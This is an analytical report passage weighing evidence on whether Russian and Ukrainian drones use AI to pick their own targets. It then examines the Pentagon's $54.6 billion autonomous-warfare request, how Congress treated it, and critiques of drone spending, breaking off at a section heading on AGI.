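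The evidence got stronger later in 2025, when Beskrestnov reported that at least three recovered V2Us had no modem or other communication channel, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. Nobody could have been steering those three when they came down. But they might still have been flying to a spot that a person chose before launch, as a cruise missile does, and using their cameras only to navigate.

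Besides the missing parts, CSIS cites how V2Us behave in combat, including selecting targets independently and flying in groups. The drones carry visual markings that help them coordinate, presumably because they have no radio and have to recognize each other by camera. CSIS drew on more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and checked its findings in interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign experts on the Russian military.

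Some of those sources are better placed than others to know what the software does. Someone who watches a V2U turn toward a parked truck can't tell whether the drone recognized the truck or had its location in memory. If a drone with no modem hit a moving vehicle, that would be close to proof that it recognized the target, because nobody could have loaded the vehicle's position in advance. CSIS uses the word "likely", which seems about right for the evidence it describes.

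CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* maintains that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. By this standard, a person would give the machine a goal, and it would plan its own route, navigate without satellites, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike. That is a much higher standard than the Pentagon's directive sets, so the V2U could fall short of it and still be an autonomous weapon under the directive.

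### Gerans with cameras

Geran is Russia's name for its version of the Iranian Shahed, a much larger drone that usually flies to fixed coordinates. Its operators therefore choose the target before launch, and a basic Geran needs no AI.

Some now also carry AI hardware. In June 2025 Beskrestnov published pictures of a Jetson Orin and an AI module from a downed Shahed-136, which UNITED24 Media described as a "machine vision" upgrade. The same drone had an eight-element antenna to resist satellite jamming, so its builders evidently still wanted it to navigate by satellite. Ukrainian intelligence also recovered a drone with the serial number MS001, which carried a Jetson and an infrared camera. Defense Mirror's *Ukraine Discovers Russian Drone Using Mobile Internet for Control* reports that the Jetson module allows automated target recognition and guidance.

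Vladyslav Klochkov, a Ukrainian major general, made a far stronger claim about the MS001. Tom's Hardware quoted him calling it a "digital predator" and saying that it identifies targets, selects the most valuable one, and strikes "without external commands."

That is hard to reconcile with a drone that has drawn press coverage for its control over mobile internet. An infrared camera and a processor might let the MS001 rank targets by value, or just help it hit the right part of a building whose coordinates it already has. Either use would count as "AI guidance" in a list of components. For the Gerans, people choose the area and software may choose the aim point, but the only evidence that software chooses the target is a general's statement.

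Ukraine also has a reason to publicize these finds, because Western chips in Russian weapons help its case for tighter export controls. Its intelligence service published details of the V2U's parts on a government portal called War&Sanctions. The chips are real, but the descriptions of what they do come from a party to the war.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The most closely examined strike took place on July 6, 2026, in Zaporizhzhia, a city less than 20 kilometers from the front. A small Russian drone dived toward a gas station, hit the wall of a building next to it and exploded. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

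The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model that began with civilian engineers and volunteers and that the Russian state later put into mass production. The New York Times investigated the attack, and the Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators it interviewed concluded that no human had been steering. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes their reasons:

- The drones had video cameras but no antennas for talking to an operator.
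- The one that killed three people flew in a group of about six, and none of the six was transmitting a radio signal.
- Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside.
- The computer was not encrypted, so experts could look at the terrain images stored on it and at code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

The first two points rule out a pilot but don't establish whether a person or software chose the target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* itself notes that a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route. The claim that software chose anything depends on the code, and the people who read the code were Ukrainian. Reporters saw and photographed the computers inside two other drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Nvidia confirmed that the module in the photograph was its product but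 could not confirm what the Russians had loaded onto it.

According to the Ukrainian account, operators sent the drone to a particular gas station, where its software looked for something it had learned to recognize, probably propane tanks. The drone might not count as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, although most coverage calls it fully autonomous. If the gas station was the target, a person selected it and the software only chose where to hit it. The weapon was autonomous if it would have dived at any propane tank it came across, because the operators had then selected only a class of target. Code that recognizes propane tanks could be used in either case.

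This limits what the three deaths can show. Whoever sent the drone chose to attack a gas station in a city, so a person made the most important decision. The Insider reports that the drone never reached its target because it could not get around a building near the station. That is a more basic failure than confusing one target with another, and a drone with no AI could have crashed into the same wall.

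Bondar said that, if the findings hold up, the strike would be the first documented case of civilians dying in a Russian attack by a drone with such a self-guiding AI system. CSIS's study of Russia also attributes civilian casualties to the V2U, but "casualties" can include people who were only injured.

According to Ukraine, Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, using both Molniyas and V2Us. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that Beskrestnov described another Molniya that struck a Ukrainian facility with only a camera and a computer on board. Russia already mass-produces the airframe, so it could build many of these drones if a computer that costs a few hundred dollars gives useful results.

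### The Hornet

Ukraine's nearest equivalent is the Hornet, a polystyrene aircraft with a two-meter wingspan. It comes from Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* gives the Hornet's price as $6,000 and its payload as 4.5 kilograms. The drone takes off from a catapult and flies on a nearly silent electric motor.

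Ukraine uses the Hornet against the trucks and fuel tankers that supply Russian forces in the south. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones toward "a rough target area over 100 miles away" and let AI direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them. Teslova (2026), relaying the BBC's report, adds that the software was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. If Brown is right, the software chooses targets within an area that people select, which makes the Hornet an autonomous weapon by the American definition.

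Other descriptions are less clear-cut. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, says that Hornets home in on their targets "semi-autonomously". Forces News, a British military outlet, reports that the drone's AI judges whether a vehicle is a viable target, but also that the drone communicates with an operator over unusual radio frequencies and sends back imagery from deep behind Russian lines. An operator who receives pictures may be able to approve or call off an attack, in which case the software would propose targets and a person would choose among them.

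Both descriptions may be correct, depending on the circumstances. A Hornet could wait for approval while its link works and, if its crew had set it up to do so, attack without approval when the link fails. As with Anduril's Altius, its legal category would then depend on its instructions. Ukraine's defense ministry says the AI in its mid-range drones helps them navigate without reliable GPS and identify targets in the final phase of flight, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). The word "identify" is consistent with either description.

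Perennial Autonomy does not publish even the Hornet's general specifications, so Militarnyi's *American Hornet* had to rely on Russian studies of the debris and on press reports. The German newspaper BILD, cited by UNITED24 Media, put the drone's range at up to 100 kilometers, while a defense source told Janes it was more than 200.

The only figure for how many Hornets Ukraine has used comes from the same source, one unnamed person. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reported in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. That total works out to about 110 a day, at least twice Beskrestnov's estimate for the V2U in 2025. It also matches the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024. At $6,000 apiece, the Hornets would have cost about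 $60 million.

Rozouvan also reports that a source in Russia's security services told the state news agency TASS that most of the Ukrainian drones attacking Russia fly autonomously. The source added that they follow pre-programmed routes and that people still control some of those sent after the most valuable targets. This supports the claim that Ukraine's drones can fly without a pilot, but not the claim that they pick their own targets, because a drone on a pre-programmed route does not choose its target.

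There is better evidence that the campaign as a whole is hurting Russia. The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* describes attacks on trucks, tankers, rail cars and vessels up to 150 miles behind the front, and credits them with cutting off key highways to Crimea. Its interviewee was an officer in the unit that created the campaign, so he had reason to be positive. But RSIS also thinks mid-range drones have begun to shift the initiative toward Ukraine.

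How much of this is due to the AI is less certain, because the Hornet is also cheap, quiet and long-ranged, and Ukraine launches many of them. The published figures don't give the share that hit something. In one video that Forces News mentions, a Russian truck dodges a Hornet at the last moment.

### The Bumblebee

The Bumblebee, a small quadcopter for use near the front, comes from the same company but leaves much less to software. The best-known account of it is a New York Times investigation by C.J. Chivers, who spent 18 months reporting on autonomous drones in Ukraine, according to DroneXL (2026).

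VTC News, a Vietnamese outlet whose article closely resembles that investigation, describes one attack. A Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses on the edge of Borysivka, a village near the border. Two Ukrainian pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but jamming brought down both. A third pilot, Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee high over the village while his navigator compared the camera picture with a digital map and confirmed the building. Lipa locked on to the building's east side and flipped a switch. The drone dived, lost its connection near the ground, continued without it and exploded against an outer wall. Nobody could tell whether any Russians were hurt, though Lipa expected them to move.

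The crew chose the village, the warehouse and the side of the warehouse, and the software flew only the last stretch. This is ordinary terminal guidance, although a good version of it. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026) describes the Bumblebee in the same way.

According to the maker's documents, the Bumblebee had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, and pilots have said the number is now many times higher. DroneXL reports a hit rate of more than 70 percent. A person had locked on to the target in these flights, so both figures are compatible with what CSIS wrote in March 2025, and neither is evidence of how well software finds targets.

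Russian technical intelligence wrote two reports on a damaged Bumblebee that it captured at the front. The analysts noted many limitations in what they took to be a prototype, but also high-quality parts, and concluded that the technology would prove effective and spread. Their praise is more credible because they had no reason to promote an American product, but they were examining hardware and did not measure how often the drone hit its targets.

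The Bumblebee V2, a later version, still seems to need a human operator. At an American demonstration, an observer told Janes that the system was not "100% perfect" and that the operator still had to nudge the speed in the final approach. The onboard computer had about the processing power of a small mobile phone.

### The claims about Ukrainian tests

The boldest claim about Ukrainian drones involves other models. According to a June 2026 report, ten drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the decision. If true, this happened months before CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield.

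The claim comes from drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). CSIS could easily have missed a test of ten drones. Kokhanovskyy could also have exaggerated the test, since a developer gains from having been first. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defense minister, has said more recently that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea, with no reported deaths so far.

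Small Wars Journal points out that attacks like these are hard to verify because a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. The surviving wreckage is also a skewed sample, because investigators learn most from drones that failed to explode. A model that always exploded would leave them little to study. The wreckage also lands on enemy territory, so Ukrainians and Russians write the technical reports on each other's drones.

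### Numbers, error rates and wrong targets

| System | Who chooses the area | Who chooses the target | Who chooses the aim point | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2U | Operators, presumably, when they load the terrain images | Probably software | Probably software | Ukrainian intelligence, wreckage, behavior in combat |
| Geran with camera | Operators | Operators, unless Klochkov is right | Possibly software | Ukrainian intelligence, wreckage |
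| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | Operators | Operators, if the target was the gas station | Reportedly software | Wreckage and code that Ukrainian experts examined |
| Hornet | Operators | Software, perhaps with an operator's approval | Probably software | Outside experts, an unnamed defense source, press reports |
| Bumblebee | Crew | Crew | Crew | Maker's documents, pilots, Russian study of a captured drone |

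The drone counts are about as uncertain as the entries in this table. The V2U estimate is a year and a half old and comes from Beskrestnov, who is also the source for the missing modems, the Shahed's AI module and one of the Molniyas. He appears to be careful and well informed, but his four pieces of evidence do not independently confirm one another. The Hornet total comes from one anonymous source and the Bumblebee total from its manufacturer. There is no comparable figure for AI-equipped Gerans and Molniyas, only individual wrecks and reports of waves of attacks in Zaporizhzhia.

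Error rates would be more useful than any of these totals, but neither army has published one for a drone that searches for its own targets. Even a small error rate can lead a drone to target many civilian vehicles if most of the traffic is civilian. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass under a drone and 100 are military. If its software recognizes 95 percent of the military vehicles but mistakes 5 percent of the civilian ones for military, it will flag 95 military vehicles and 45 civilian ones. Almost a third of its targets would be civilian, although the software is right 95 percent of the time. If 900 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, under 1 percent of its targets would be civilian.

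The same software could therefore be fairly safe on a supply road that civilians avoid and very dangerous on an ordinary highway. A tester would need to know both the error rates and the traffic, and a drone that sends no data back leaves no record of either for others to check. Ukraine relies on searching drones far behind Russian lines, perhaps partly because its own soldiers aren't there. That makes an attack on friendly troops, the mistake that Bondar's military contacts feared most, much less likely.

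Strikes on the wrong target are the hardest to count, because investigators have to know what the intended target was. If a drone burns a civilian truck, its software may have mistaken the truck for a military one, an operator may have approved the attack in error, or someone may have meant to hit civilian trucks, and the damage looks the same in each case. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had readable code and several intact drones to compare, but could still say only that the target was "probably" the propane tanks.

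## The Pentagon's $54.6 billion request for autonomous warfare

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that had received $225.9 million the year before. That appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request came after four years of combat in Ukraine, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that the war had changed officials' minds, because the headline percentage increase exaggerates the change and Ukraine was only one of several wars that officials had in mind.

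### From Replicator to DAWG

The Biden administration launched Replicator in 2023 to give American forces several thousand attritable drones (cheap enough to lose) within 18 to 24 months. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* describes the program as a strategic counter to China. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, at least a hundred times as much as a typical FPV drone.

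Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who wrote the study for the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed two program officials, and both blamed bureaucracy. Replicator had no budget line of its own because the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, wanted to avoid creating another bureaucracy. Its money came through the military services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services picked the aircraft, and separate offices then managed the Switchblade's airframe and its munition.

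The Switchblade had already struggled in Ukraine, where its makers had not prepared it for heavy jamming. The Pentagon still made it the bulk of its flagship drone program, which counts against the idea that the war was shaping American purchases in those years.

DAWG emphasized software more when it absorbed Replicator in late 2025. Defense One reports that Replicator never bought software able to command large groups of different drones. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said DAWG was already testing such "orchestration tools" with companies. The Pentagon has also chosen Shield AI to install its Hivemind piloting software on LUCAS, an American attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed.

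### What the money would buy

Hurst presented the request on April 21. It included $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (supply under attack), according to the Department of Defense's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*. Another $21 billion was for munitions, counter-drone technology and larger systems such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters. The two amounts total about $75 billion.

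Part of DAWG's widely reported 24,000 percent increase comes from relabeling. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covers "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, training and maintenance, and brings them under one office's oversight for the first time. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* reports that the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems across the whole department the year before. If the two categories are roughly the same, the increase is fourfold, which is still huge but believable. Hurst spoke of tripling the spending on drones and counter-drone systems.

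The yearly increase could be smaller still, because DAWG would have up to five years to spend the money. Spread evenly over five years, $53.6 billion is about $10.7 billion a year, less than the $13.4 billion sought for fiscal 2026 alone. DAWG could also spend it all in two years, at $26.8 billion a year. The request does not specify the pace of spending or whether later budgets would add more.

The Pentagon's budget documents gave few details of what DAWG would buy. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said at a hearing that the Drone Dominance program would handle small FPV drones, while DAWG would take the lead on larger attack drones and small uncrewed boats. The Finnish news site Verkkouutiset reported his remarks in *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*.

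Officials gave different accounts of how the Pentagon would spend the money. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney of the Joint Staff said research funding made sense because drone technology changes within weeks, and that nobody typically uses such funds to buy a large lot of one thing. The official who spoke to Task & Purpose said the early years would emphasize procurement, operations and training. Hurst said all the drone money was going into existing systems and technologies. The share of the money that would go to AI is unknown.

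### What Congress had done by December 2026

Only $1 billion of the DAWG request was in the Pentagon's regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The other 98 percent depended on a $350 billion reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain spending with a simple majority, so Republicans could have approved the money without Democratic votes.

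Hurst said the Pentagon had put DAWG in the reconciliation bill because reconciliation money is more flexible, suits one-time increases and fits technology that changes quickly. But Insinna (2026) reported in *'Not an option'* that in June two senior Republican appropriators, Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, doubted that the bill would pass. The House Appropriations Committee called the funding strategy "risky and uncoordinated".

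The Senate Armed Services Committee was more enthusiastic about the organization. In June it proposed a combatant command for robotic warfare under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). However, that committee writes the annual policy bill, and the appropriators decide the funding.

Senate appropriators released their own bill in November. It shifted nearly $69 billion of the administration's reconciliation request into regular spending, but drone programs fared poorly. The table compares the committee's choices, listed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, with the amounts sought through reconciliation. Those amounts come from the committee, MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

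| Item | Sought through reconciliation | Moved into the Senate bill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiyear munitions contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 93% |
| F-35 fighters | $6.7 billion | $5.7 billion | 85% |
| Golden Dome missile defense | $17.1 billion | $9.4 billion | 55% |
| DAWG | $53.6 billion | $3 billion | 6% |

The comparison is a little unfair to DAWG, since its $53.6 billion was meant to last up to five years. If that money is spread evenly over five years, $3 billion is 28 percent of one year's $10.7 billion, still the lowest percentage in the table.

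The Senate Appropriations Committee objected to one-time money, not to drones. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* points out that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress passed them. Defense One also doubts that DAWG has enough contracting officers and lawyers to commit so much in a year. And $3 billion is 13 times what DAWG had before. More worrying for the program's supporters, the committee spread the money across the services, which is close to the arrangement that Replicator's officials blamed for its failure.

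The Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and were due to take control in January 2027. In mid-November Senate Majority Leader John Thune still called reconciliation an open question, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Within days, Defense Daily's *Coons* reported that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, predicted a final total "closer to a trillion than $1.5 [trillion]". Neither chamber had passed its defense spending bill by then, according to a Breaking Defense story reposted on VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons* page. In early December President Trump insisted that the $1.5 trillion "cannot be cut!", but Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* said the reconciliation bill appeared to be at a dead end.

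A stopgap law was funding the Pentagon until December 11. Such laws extend regular appropriations but not reconciliation programs, so DAWG was presumably still operating on about its old $225.9 million a year. As of early December, Congress had not provided the $54.6 billion and probably never would, so citing it as American spending on autonomous warfare is inaccurate.

### How much of the request goes back to Ukraine

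At least one senior official cited the war in Ukraine when explaining the request. Whitney told DefenseScoop that Ukraine could conduct "drone-on-drone type warfare" and do it "at cost and scale", an ability the Pentagon needed to learn to use to protect its own forces. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that the wars in Ukraine and Iran routinely involve thousands of low-cost systems, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*.

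Both men were impressed by how cheap and numerous the drones were, and neither mentioned AI guidance or hit rates. The Drone Dominance program is probably the clearest case of Ukrainian combat experience winning over American buyers, and there too, AI was not what won them over. Steckler reports that SkyFall, a Ukrainian company, and its British partner placed first in the program's first phase with 99.3 points out of 100, with more than $1 billion in contracts at stake. Their drone was on a fiber-optic cable, so it needed no AI to get through jamming.

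DAWG's interest in orchestration software is harder to trace to Ukraine, because there is little combat evidence there that one operator will soon command hundreds of drones. Steckler writes that swarms in Ukraine are still immature and have at least one pilot in control. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, which sells AI guidance for Ukrainian drones, called the state of swarming "overstated".

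China explains the request at least as well as Ukraine does. Replicator's drones were mainly for the Pacific, and Verkkouutiset mentions American plans to fill the Taiwan Strait with swarms of uncrewed boats if China invades. Larger attack drones and small boats, the weapons Wicker assigned to DAWG, are much better suited to that plan than to trench warfare in the Donbas. Both explanations can be true, since Replicator began more than a year after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Pentagon may have wanted drones because of China and learned from Ukraine that cheap ones were worth buying.

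The 2026 war with Iran is less likely to have prompted the request. Hurst told reporters that the Pentagon had drawn up the budget before the war, according to Scripps News' *Pentagon’s 2027 budget proposes big spending on munitions for Iran conflict*. This doesn't rule out earlier fighting in the region, such as the US Navy's battles with the Houthis around the Red Sea in 2024. The war matters more in how officials have since defended the request. When Senator Joni Ernst asked Michael in May whether the rules on autonomous weapons were keeping up with DAWG, he said they needed updating, partly because of "the lessons we learned in Iran". His examples were finding mines in the Strait of Hormuz and intercepting Chinese hypersonic missiles, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

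An official can hardly learn about cheap long-range drones from only one of these wars, because both involve versions of the Shahed, which Iran designed. Russia fires its own version at Ukrainian cities, and the United States copied the Shahed and used the copy against Iran.

Domestic industry was also a factor. Hurst said the whole defense budget could create more than 800,000 American jobs, but that support for the industrial base was entirely separate from the drone money, which makes jobs a weak explanation for DAWG in particular. However, the Pentagon official who described DAWG's spending plan said it would taper purchases in later years to keep production lines open, so industry was at least a consideration in the timing.

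Ukraine therefore looks like one cause among several, and it seems to have influenced what kind of drone the Pentagon wanted more than why it wanted drones. None of the officials' explanations is based on the evidence that AI makes drones hit their targets more often, although that is the strongest AI result from the war.

### What a drone budget shows about AGI

Nothing in the fiscal 2027 request suggests that officials took money from AGI work to pay for drones. The request was 42 percent larger than the previous year's budget, and Hurst boasted that it had no tension between modernizing the force and keeping it ready. Because it asked for more of nearly everything, the request does not show what the department would give up.

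MeriTalk reports that the same reconciliation request also included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. That is only 14 percent less than the amount for drones. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) describes what may be the largest part of this, a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal" of secure data centers, supercomputers and graphics processors. This hardware suits frontier models far better than the small models on attack drones.

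That isn't evidence of concern about AGI either, since a ministry could buy supercomputers because it expects large models to be good at sorting intelligence. But the $46 billion is evidence against the idea that enthusiasm for drones had driven out interest in other kinds of AI. Michael's testimony is too. At the hearing where he discussed DAWG and autonomous weapons, he also warned that China was copying American frontier models and removing their safeguards, which could make them useful for cyber, biological or chemical weapons.

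Comparing budgets is even less useful because building hardware costs far more than studying a problem. If the Pentagon hired 100 specialists to work only on AGI, at $300,000 a year each, they would cost $30 million a year, or about 0.06 percent of the DAWG request. A committee like the one Congress has told the Pentagon to form on AGI costs far less.

Private funding for frontier models also distorts the comparison. Michael estimated that American laboratories would spend hundreds of billions of dollars over the next couple of years, and the Pentagon can contract for access to the resulting models. One-way attack drones have no comparable group of private buyers, so the Pentagon has to pay for them itself if it wants large numbers.

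If the final total is near $1 trillion, as Coons expects, officials will have to choose between drones, data centers and everything else. Those choices would show their priorities more clearly than a larger budget would, though they still wouldn't directly measure concern about AGI.

### Bronk's case against copying Ukraine

Four months before the request, Justin Bronk, who studies airpower at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, published the best-known objection to this kind of spending. His *Foreign Affairs* article *America's Drone Delusion* (Bronk, 2025) disputes that buying large numbers of AI-enabled drones would strengthen American defenses against China.

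Bronk writes that small drones account for up to 70 percent of casualties on some parts of the front in Ukraine, and that the US Army is behind Russia and China in both drones and defenses against them. But he attributes the drones' success to the conditions of this war. Neither side controls the air, so neither can rely on aircraft to hit the other's troops. Both lost many of their tanks and best units early on, and neither has managed a large combined-arms armored offensive since mid-2023. Instead, small groups of infantry attack through minefields along a thinly held front of more than 600 miles. Cheap quadcopters do well in these conditions, partly because they make up for airpower and artillery that the armies lack.

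The United States has a large air force and would not fight China in trenches. Bronk expects aircraft, warships and missiles to decide a war in the Indo-Pacific. He points out that China has the world's largest drone industry and still gives priority to crewed aircraft and large warships. He fears that if the United States spends too much on drones, it will lose its slim remaining lead in the weapons that matter most. He adds that many Western drones marketed as "transformational" after vaguely described use in Ukraine had failed there because of jamming and harsh conditions.

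Geography supports his point about FPV drones. They usually fly 5 to 15 kilometers, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. American troops defending an island might use FPV drones on a beach, but the drones would be useless for most of the fight.

Bronk's argument works less well against DAWG, which was to concentrate on larger drones and boats. Conditions on a static front explain why a quadcopter is useful but are little help in judging a drone that flies hundreds of kilometers. The request also didn't make the trade he warned about, since it sought $102 billion for F-35, F-47 and B-21 aircraft and $66 billion for ships. That trade would arise only if Congress provided much less than the Pentagon asked for. Senate appropriators then did roughly what Bronk would have wanted, keeping most of the money for F-35s and munitions and little for drones. But their stated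 reasons were steady funding and depleted munitions stocks, and they didn't say that Ukraine was a bad guide.

Mandle (2025) took a similar view to Bronk's in the same month, arguing that drones are an evolution in warfare and have not made conventional forces obsolete. He allowed that full autonomy might change this. If he is right, the evidence from terminal guidance matters less to a planner in the Pacific than the much weaker evidence about drones that search for their own targets.

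### The reply from advocates of precise mass

Supporters of cheap drones often call for "precise mass", meaning accurate weapons in very large numbers. The phrase comes from a Foreign Affairs article by Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* cites it in a discussion of both sides of the argument. In *America Is Fighting the Wrong Drone War*, Ahmad and Clarke (2026) argue that cheap, expendable drones are now the most important kind, and that the United States is poorly prepared for this after two decades of using a few expensive drones to hunt terrorists.

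Their best evidence against Bronk comes from Iran. The Gulf has no trenches, and the United States has a powerful air force there, yet cheap drones still did serious damage. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Task & Purpose that $100,000 drones were destroying radars worth many millions. Even if only one drone in 40 gets through the defenses, the attacker spends $4 million to destroy a $5 million radar. Steckler concludes from Ukraine and the Gulf that "abundant, precise mass dictates operational outcomes in modern war".

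That last claim goes too far, and some of Steckler's own evidence counts against it. He writes that the enormous American and Israeli bombing campaign in Iran struggled to produce good strategic results, so striking many targets evidently isn't enough. The reply also doesn't settle the question of Taiwan, because radars stay in one place, while warships move, shoot back and sail far from the launch site. The reply does show that drones can be valuable outside a stalemate on land, which a reader wouldn't expect from Bronk's account of quadcopters.

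Most of this is an argument for cheap drones rather than for AI. A Shahed can fly to a radar's coordinates without AI. But nobody can load a moving ship's position hours in advance, and China would try to jam any link used to update it. Uncrewed weapons used against ships in the Taiwan Strait may therefore depend on software that finds targets by itself.

American production capacity is another problem. *The United States Is Losing the Drone Warfare Competition*, in The American Conservative, quotes two former National Security Council staff members who wrote that no American or European military can produce such cheap and adaptable drones in quantity. Advocates take this as a reason to spend more, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that the money would buy what they want.

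### Eight barriers to adoption

Steckler's August 2026 study is about what happens after the Pentagon has decided it wants autonomous drones. He sorts the obstacles into eight groups and illustrates them mostly with American cases.

| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on a small device perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions |
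| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing old Shadow drones with Apache helicopters for a decade, although it made crews no more effective |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator had to use the services' money and contracts |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer says drones cost 100 times more to build in the United States, because of limits on Chinese parts |
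| Testing requirements | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, first flew in 2013 but was not ready for operations until 2019 |
| Integration | During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain put off installing an AI update that he or she did not trust in combat |
| Oversight | Pilots have waited anywhere from five minutes to an hour for clearance to attack |

In an American policy study, Steckler repeats CSIS's interview-based estimate of hit rates with AI guidance. He is otherwise cautious about autonomy, perhaps too cautious. He writes that all unmanned systems still need at least one human pilot, which is hard to reconcile with the Russian V2Us that had no modem.

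More money would help most with industrial capacity by paying for factories and parts, although Steckler doubts that this can happen quickly while China dominates the supply of motors, batteries and simpler chips. Ukrainian drone workers earn around $500 a month, about a tenth of what comparable American workers earn, so a drone that is cheap to build in Ukraine may not be cheap to build in the United States.

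Changing military culture with money is much harder. In 2006 an Army task force in Iraq paired drones with Apache helicopters, and its commander said mission success rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. The Army could have responded by giving drones a larger role. Instead, from 2014 it made the Shadow drone an assistant to helicopter crews, a job for which it was too slow to launch and too sensitive to weather. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the pairing, and it still praised the pairing in 2024, months after announcing its end. The early result was good combat evidence, but the Army drew the wrong conclusion from it and then ignored the later evidence for years.

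In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent, which could weaken the evidence on whether new drones work. Ukraine cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and its soldiers find out at the front whether a drone works. American forces in peacetime can't test drones in combat, so they depend more on formal trials. An office with $53.6 billion to spend on new drones would need more testing, and Steckler warns that higher funding can push the Pentagon into buying immature technology.

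He thinks a major war would remove most of the barriers, as it did in Ukraine, but perhaps too late to help. He cites the LUCAS drone as an example of faster progress in a smaller war. Its manufacturer, SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, won its contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The Army has also moved fairly quickly. It had delivered nearly 1,500 of its "launched effects", a family of small drones, to 11 divisions and three task forces by late November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

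The LUCAS contract was worth $30 million. DAWG could have paid for seven like it out of the $225.9 million it already had.

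## The argument that the pursuit of AGI distracts from military adoption

The Pentagon requested more money for nearly everything, so officials did not have to choose between drones and AGI. Several well-known writers on defense and technology argue in essays that the United States gives too much attention to AGI and too little to using the AI it already has. If the war in Ukraine has turned people against concern about AGI, these essays should show it, but they hardly mention the war.

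Michael Horowitz is the most telling case, because he takes drones very seriously. He helped start Replicator while he was at the Pentagon, and "precise mass" is his phrase. In September 2025 he and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published an essay in Foreign Affairs, *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, that never mentions Ukraine, Russia or drones.

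### The essay premise by premise

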